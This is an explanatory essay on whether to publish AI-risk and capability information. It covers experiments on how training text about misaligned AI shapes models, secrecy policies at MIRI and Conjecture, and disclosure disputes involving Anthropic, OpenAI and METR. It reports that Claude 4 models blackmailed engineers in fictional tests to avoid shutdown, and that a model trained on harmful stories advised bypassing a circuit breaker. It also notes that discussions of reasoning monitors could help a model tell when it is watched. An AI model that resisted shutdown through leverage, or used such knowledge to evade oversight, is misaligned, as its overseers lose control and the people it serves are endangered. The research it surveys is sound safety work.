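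If Roko had kept the idea private, or emailed Yudkowsky, there would have been no story, and Roko later regretted posting it. Deleting the post, unlike never posting it, was visible to other people. Bostrom warns that anyone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. LessWrong's ban also kept objections off the site whose users could best explain them. Outsiders could read the argument without the replies and easily suppose that LessWrong's users believed it, though most did not.

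One case can't show how often suppression fails, since we wouldn't hear about worrying posts that moderators deleted and everyone forgot. But Yudkowsky's experience supports Alexander's decision to recommend silence as a personal virtue without demanding it of others.

### Could writing about bad AI produce bad AI?

Companies train language models on internet text, which includes science fiction about murderous robots and serious research on how AI might deceive people. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), worried that a model that learns to predict blog posts about how powerful AI will probably have bad goals might become more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted experiments to test this, and quick action by AI companies if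 they confirmed the effect. He told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was the first to comment on Turner's post. He agreed with its claims but wanted a prominent disclaimer that people should still discuss how AI could go wrong, because he expected others to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who worried about AI. Turner at first thought this was too much defensive writing, and said that whether such texts do more harm than good was an empirical question. But he added a notice telling readers to intervene on AI training and not on human conversations. He didn't think pessimists should stop sharing their opinions, or that their silence would make a difference among the trillions of other tokens (words and pieces of words) that models are trained on.

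Another commenter argued that the warnings could have been a mistake only if ordinary human text was safe to train on and only text about misaligned AI was dangerous. If ordinary text was dangerous anyway, people needed to discuss the danger. And even if it was safe, it was too late to keep stories about misaligned AI out of the record once *2001: A Space Odyssey* existed. This is a good reply to anyone who wants complete silence, but if each additional story made models slightly worse, it might still be better to write fewer of them.

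### What the experiments found

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems have, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

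The researchers had other AI models write thousands of documents about AIs in situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. They left out the remaining 1,503 questions to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
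| Almost nothing, after filtering | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model comes closest to a test of silence, because it suggests what might have happened if hardly anyone had written about AI. It chose the misaligned option less often, by 14 and 18 percentage points, which gives the worry some support. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the training data, and no group of cautious writers could remove that much by keeping quiet.

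The result for badly behaved AI is more relevant to someone deciding whether to publish. More than five billion additional tokens raised the rate by six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. Five billion tokens is the length of 250,000 essays of 20,000 tokens each, so one essay presumably has a tiny effect.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both gave results similar to adding good examples alone. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they have to mention the harmful action.

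Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. Surprisingly, the model given bad examples now did better than the one given ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

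These are answers to two-option questions, many closely related to the added documents, and the researchers could afford only one training run per model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive reasoning training but no safety training.

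The good examples still helped and the bad ones still hurt on the questions from Tice and colleagues, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document usually had similar effects, and both versions of the model did at least as well as the one trained on neither. Average scores did not differ significantly when the models worked on tasks by themselves. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AI behaved better. OpenAI had no good explanation, but suggested that documents about either kind of AI might make the issue more salient to a model, so that it later learns good behaviour more easily. If so, writers who warn about misalignment may occasionally be helping.

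Anthropic had better results with different material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not prepared the models to act as agents. In unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. Training on positive stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in such tests almost to zero.

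A commenter on Turner's post imagined having an AI insert remarks into dangerous texts, saying how awful what they described would be and what a good AI would do instead, but thought this sounded far-fetched. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did something very similar in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about a tenth of a model's training documents. Models trained on these reflections from the start made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but filtering out harmful documents didn't lead to the same improvement. Adding the reflections only near the end of training didn't help with the dilemmas either, whereas Tice and colleagues had found that late additions worked nearly as well as early ones.

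### How much the stories matter

Later training can easily outweigh documents like these. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. The model then received 8,192 practice examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the practice examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

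In another experiment, the practice examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised the same model's compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. Together with Anthropic's findings, this suggests that stories matter most in situations that later training doesn't cover. Training can't cover every situation, so the worry remains, but developers have much more control over it than writers do.

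Writers would also have to avoid more than the subject of AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training assistants on very short stories in which human helpers give harmful advice after someone insults them. The assistants began to do the same, and one recommended that a rude user bypass a circuit breaker that kept tripping. The stories were far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary training data, but the result suggests that even if writers stopped discussing AI, assistants could still learn bad behavior from stories about people.

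Filtering can still be useful. Tice and colleagues note that detailed discussions of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching, and that developers might remove such discussions. Another commenter under Turner's post thought website owners should try to stop AI companies from collecting pages about misalignment. Both proposals let people keep talking to each other, but they have a drawback, because researchers who want AI to help make more powerful AI safe need it to understand what can go wrong.

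### The charge against "AI 2027"

Alexander has faced a version of this objection himself. In 2025 he, Kokotajlo and several others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race to build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. Some readers told them not to write such scenarios because doing so might cause the misalignment they feared.

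The AI Futures Project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than internet text does, and that one more story about misaligned AI would make a negligible difference. If the effect proved serious, companies could remove such stories from the training data, which would be easier than getting everyone to stop talking. They could also add a million stories about AIs that behave well. The group thinks people will already have failed if they ever switch on a superintelligence while hoping that its reading hasn't corrupted it.

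The experiments mostly support this reply, including its guess about good stories. Its weakest point is the claim that Claude 4 didn't really behave like an AI from science fiction, since Anthropic later blamed science fiction for the blackmail. A commenter under the reply had already suggested that models fall back on characters from their training data when post-training hasn't prepared them for a situation.

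A related charge is that the scenario could help cause the race it describes. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a forum discussion, suggests race dynamics as a possible example and connects them to *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on competition with China over AI. The same reasoning applies to "AI 2027". If American officials read that China will race, and Chinese officials read that America will, each side has a reason to start. This resembles what Bostrom calls a norm hazard, except that a forecast may turn out to be false.

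The AI Futures Project's reply is about misalignment, and much of it doesn't apply to this charge. One scenario may be a tiny part of a language model's training data, but an official reads far fewer documents, and nobody can filter what officials have already read. The project can still argue that getting people to think about the future of AI does more good than harm, but that depends on how much of the scenario readers believe. Believing that superhuman AI is coming soon gives them a reason to race if they don't also believe it may kill them, and a reason to slow down if they do.

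## Whether to publish findings that make AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safer can also produce *capability insights*, findings that help people build more powerful AI. In the 2010s, researchers who worried about safety helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, since nobody could write down everything they wanted from it. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money into building larger models.

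It is hard to tell in advance whether a finding will make AI more capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for a result, so that users know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it doesn't speed up anyone's work. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to invent programs that can. Someone with a new theory of how AI works may not know for five or ten years which of the two it resembles.

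### MIRI's private research

In 2018 Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results to itself. Staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI had reasons not to publish besides the fear of capability insights. Its researchers had noticed that they flinched from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. At closed retreats, where they knew nothing would get out, they reported thinking more freely, much as the doctor's patient spoke more freely after a similar promise. They could have an idea first and decide later whether it was dangerous. Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from half-formed thoughts. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which other physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

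MIRI expected that keeping its findings private would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors that work they couldn't see was worth funding. Other people might also waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported limited progress in the research it had been most excited about, and began looking for another strategy. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI published little of its private work, so outsiders can't tell whether it held back a dangerous idea or only unsuccessful ones. Outsiders had the same doubt about DeepMind's silence.

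### How much should safety researchers hide?

Alexander wrote "Should AI Be Open?" in December 2015, just after OpenAI launched with a promise to share its research. He thought sharing would be sensible if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because it would prevent anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. But if AI could improve very suddenly and was hard to control, he thought publishing everything would put careful developers behind careless ones, who would use the same designs without stopping to check them.

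Soares returned to the problem in 2023, when he wrote about interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. He supported the research and thought secrecy would stunt a young field that was probably not yet close to any major capability insight. But he expected that before researchers understood models well enough to make a real difference, they would stumble on ways to make them more powerful. He thought they would need to stop publishing before that happened. He wanted a network of people in different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more urgent to stop people openly publishing research meant only to make AI more powerful.

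His advice depends on researchers noticing that they are getting close, which MIRI had already said was hard.

Tamsin Leake, founder of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, wanted researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI straight away. In 2024 Leake argued that people trying to build superintelligence greatly outnumber those trying to make it safe, and have far more money, so almost any published idea about AI helps the first group more. A finding would therefore be worth publishing only if it helped safety more than capabilities, which Leake thought was very rare. Leake said researchers should discuss their ideas only with trusted colleagues and, until someone builds a proper way of doing that, mostly keep them to themselves. Leake's advice to anyone who finds this too difficult was to stop thinking about AI and take up a video game.

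One commenter replied that people can't do their best thinking in such secrecy. This seems to contradict what MIRI's staff reported, but they could talk to each other, while Leake's researcher may have no one to talk to.

Another commenter thought Leake overestimated the value of ideas, because AI labs already have more than they can try, and everyone there is promoting a favourite. The labs don't know which ideas work. If so, a speculative blog post does little harm, while a careful experiment is much more useful to a rival. This is a problem for safety researchers, because the evidence that makes their work worth reading also gives rivals a reason to copy it. A third commenter added that people outside the leading labs tend to overrate how new their insights are, and will keep doing so if they are too frightened to investigate them.

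### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

In 2022 Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, published its internal policy on infohazards, by which it meant only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. Staff classify each project as secret, private or public. They may share secrets only with people named on a written list, and private information only with an agreed group, such as Conjecture and one other lab. They may discuss public information with anyone, but should use some discretion. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, acts as coordinator. He knows every secret, helps to classify projects and judges whether a leak was deliberate. Conjecture fires anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers.

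Conjecture's rules also cover techniques that are already published. Staff are not allowed to tell outsiders that the company uses such a technique to train models faster, because this would draw attention to it. Bostrom calls this risk an attention hazard.

Conjecture keeps its lists short because large groups leak. If each person independently keeps the company's secrets with probability *p*, all *n* people keep them with probability *p*ⁿ. Conjecture worked this out for 30 people, and comparing its results with the figures for five shows how much a short list helps.

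| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | All 5 keep them | All 30 keep them |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Colleagues share habits, training and a fear of dismissal, so they are not really independent. If they tend to be careful or careless together, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than in the table. The calculation also treats everyone as equally reliable, and a slip to a friend as no less serious than an email to a rival. It leaves out time, though Conjecture notes that people find it easier to keep a secret for a month than for ten years. The percentages are therefore only illustrative, but telling another person never makes a secret safer.

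Under Conjecture's secrecy policy, staff who are asked directly should admit that the policy exists and explain why they withhold things. This partly answers the worry that people who stay silent for the greater good may also deceive for it. But the accompanying advice is to usually avoid implying that infohazards exist, and to talk about other work instead, so a visitor who doesn't ask may wrongly assume that Conjecture has no secrets.

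Alexander thought silence was hard because nobody rewards it. Conjecture at least tried to keep its employees from being penalised for it. They were not supposed to lose standing with colleagues for keeping a secret, or to gain any for knowing one. The company also recognised that staff who couldn't discuss their work might become lonely, and considered giving them a confidant who would know only the outline of a project.

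A commenter who generally liked the policy worried that the coordinator would have nobody to talk to about the company's whole strategy, and suggested that two people know everything. Another wanted a report after six months on how the rules had worked, but acknowledged that Conjecture might have trouble writing one without leaking something.

### When any one of ten people can publish

A finding can also get out because somebody believes it is safe. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the person most optimistic about the results decides for the whole group, and that person is often mistaken.

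Suppose ten researchers separately discover the same way to make AI more powerful, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each is careful and has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes it.

This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If they have all read the same arguments, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure falls towards 10%. It also assumes that publishing is harmful. If publishing would do good, and the danger is that people are too timid, it helps to have ten people who could each publish.

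Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position talk to each other or defer to the group's judgement. A researcher who has found something that others have probably found too should at least wonder why none of them has published it. But the others may not have found it, and asking them would reveal it.

Conjecture's rules prevent this error but make the opposite one more likely. Everybody on the project and the coordinator must agree before a secret becomes private. If ten people must all agree to release a *harmless* finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that it stays secret. A majority vote would make either error much less likely, since on the same assumptions the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is about one in 7,000. One commenter proposed a compromise in which one person decides and a set number of others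 can veto the decision.

### Telling people what AI can do

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, argued for sharing more in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it for ARC Evals, a team that tested whether AI models could do dangerous things and later became the independent organisation METR. He wanted the team to publish its tests, its results and its observations about what models did well or badly, especially when working as agents, which carry out a task in a series of steps.

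Christiano thought people were more likely to cause a disaster by underestimating AI than by learning too much about it. A company that underestimates its model may not protect it well enough from theft, or may trust a safety test without realising that the model can tell it is being tested. Governments also respond to what AI can demonstrably do. The people pushing AI forward fastest work with the models every day, so they have the least to learn from a published evaluation.

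Christiano accepted that publishing would attract some investment and speed up progress, but thought part of the lost time would come back, because developers who make the easy improvements now can't make them again later. He guessed that if publishing brings powerful AI forward by one day, slower progress afterwards would return about half a day. That later time is more valuable, because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves and politicians are paying attention. If a day then is worth *v* days now, the net effect is 0.5*v* − 1. Christiano guessed that *v* is about 2 for technical research, which makes the net effect zero, and thought it was higher for policy. But he thought the share of a day that comes back could reasonably be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

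He guessed that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration, though he called this a wild guess, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure either one. His argument mostly supports publishing what models can do. He would include small improvements in how to build agents mainly where the results are hard to report without them.

Christiano also considered whether he was an example of the unilateralist's curse. He thought small groups shouldn't go against the consensus about a risk, but believed most researchers who think about AI safety favoured sharing this kind of information. He said he would become more sceptical if he learned most opposed it.

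### Training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race to AGI worse. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explained that he had changed his mind because he now expected rivals to race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and China's government to find out through spying anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

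Secrecy would therefore mostly keep out people who could help. Kokotajlo guessed that the public usually learned of a new AI capability three to nine months after it was developed, and he expected companies to wait longer before disclosing capabilities as AI became more powerful. A few dozen people would then decide whether an AI smarter than themselves was safe, under pressure to conclude that it was. Even if they judged correctly, they would hold enormous power over everyone else.

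He proposed that companies publish their best internal test results and their reasons for thinking their systems safe, let employees criticise those reasons in public, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use. He thought this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into finding problems. He did not want companies to give away the models themselves.

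A commenter replied that American companies probably don't spy on each other as successfully as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo's measures would show competitors which research directions work, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the leader's outputs. Another commenter answered that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. On this view, the important question is whether companies would spend less on safety if the race were closer. The first commenter was largely sympathetic, but suggested that information should ideally flow only from reckless companies to careful ones. A rule requiring every company to disclose the same things can't achieve that, and few companies would identify themselves as reckless.

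### Announcing a weakness without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They didn't say which algorithms were affected or how they found the weaknesses.

Attackers still learned from the announcement that there is something to find and that AI can help find it. They also learned where not to look, because the companies ruled out the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. In Bostrom's terms, the companies accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard.

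They had a good reason to accept it, because thousands of organisations need to replace the old cryptography and are unlikely to hurry unless someone tells them why. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own replacement forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Defenders only need to know that the old systems are weak, whereas an attacker needs the method. Few capability insights can be separated this cleanly, since a safety researcher and a competitor may want the same details.

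Both companies found weaknesses within months, which suggests that silence would not have worked for long. They also noted that American labs are not the only ones and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The US government could check what the companies withheld. It referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December and called for a faster move to the post-quantum standards. The public has to take more on trust, including the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery.

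This looks more like restraint than commercial secrecy. Neither company sells code-breaking, and researchers who break widely used cryptography normally become famous by publishing their methods. But announcing that an unreleased model can break it is good advertising.

### Anthropic's redactions

The motives are harder to separate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised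 them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Competitors still learned that using AI for research seems worthwhile, which may be what they most needed to know before investing in it. The redactions presumably hide details of how to do it.

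METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Anthropic's control over the evidence didn't produce a flattering verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

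But hardly anyone could check METR's reasoning. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, far fewer than Kokotajlo's ten thousand. More readers would have been most useful for the redacted evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, and one said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

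A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said this was because the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

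Both reasons can be true, because anything that would help a competitor catch up is both valuable to Anthropic and likely to speed up AI. How Anthropic uses the information is more revealing. A company that hides a method from others while using it to move faster protects its lead, but it slows AI down only if its rivals would otherwise have gone faster still. It can argue that it is more careful than they are, but every company can believe that about itself. White also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Supporting a limit that would also bind Anthropic is better evidence of restraint than the redactions, as long as the company keeps supporting it when a real limit would hurt its interests.

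The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. Members of Parliament don't build AI, so White's two reasons justify keeping the evidence from them only if they might leak it, which is a fair worry. If fifteen members and staff read it and each is 95% likely to keep it secret, Conjecture's formula gives a 46% chance that nobody leaks it. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting only two or three of them read it, in a locked room and without taking copies.
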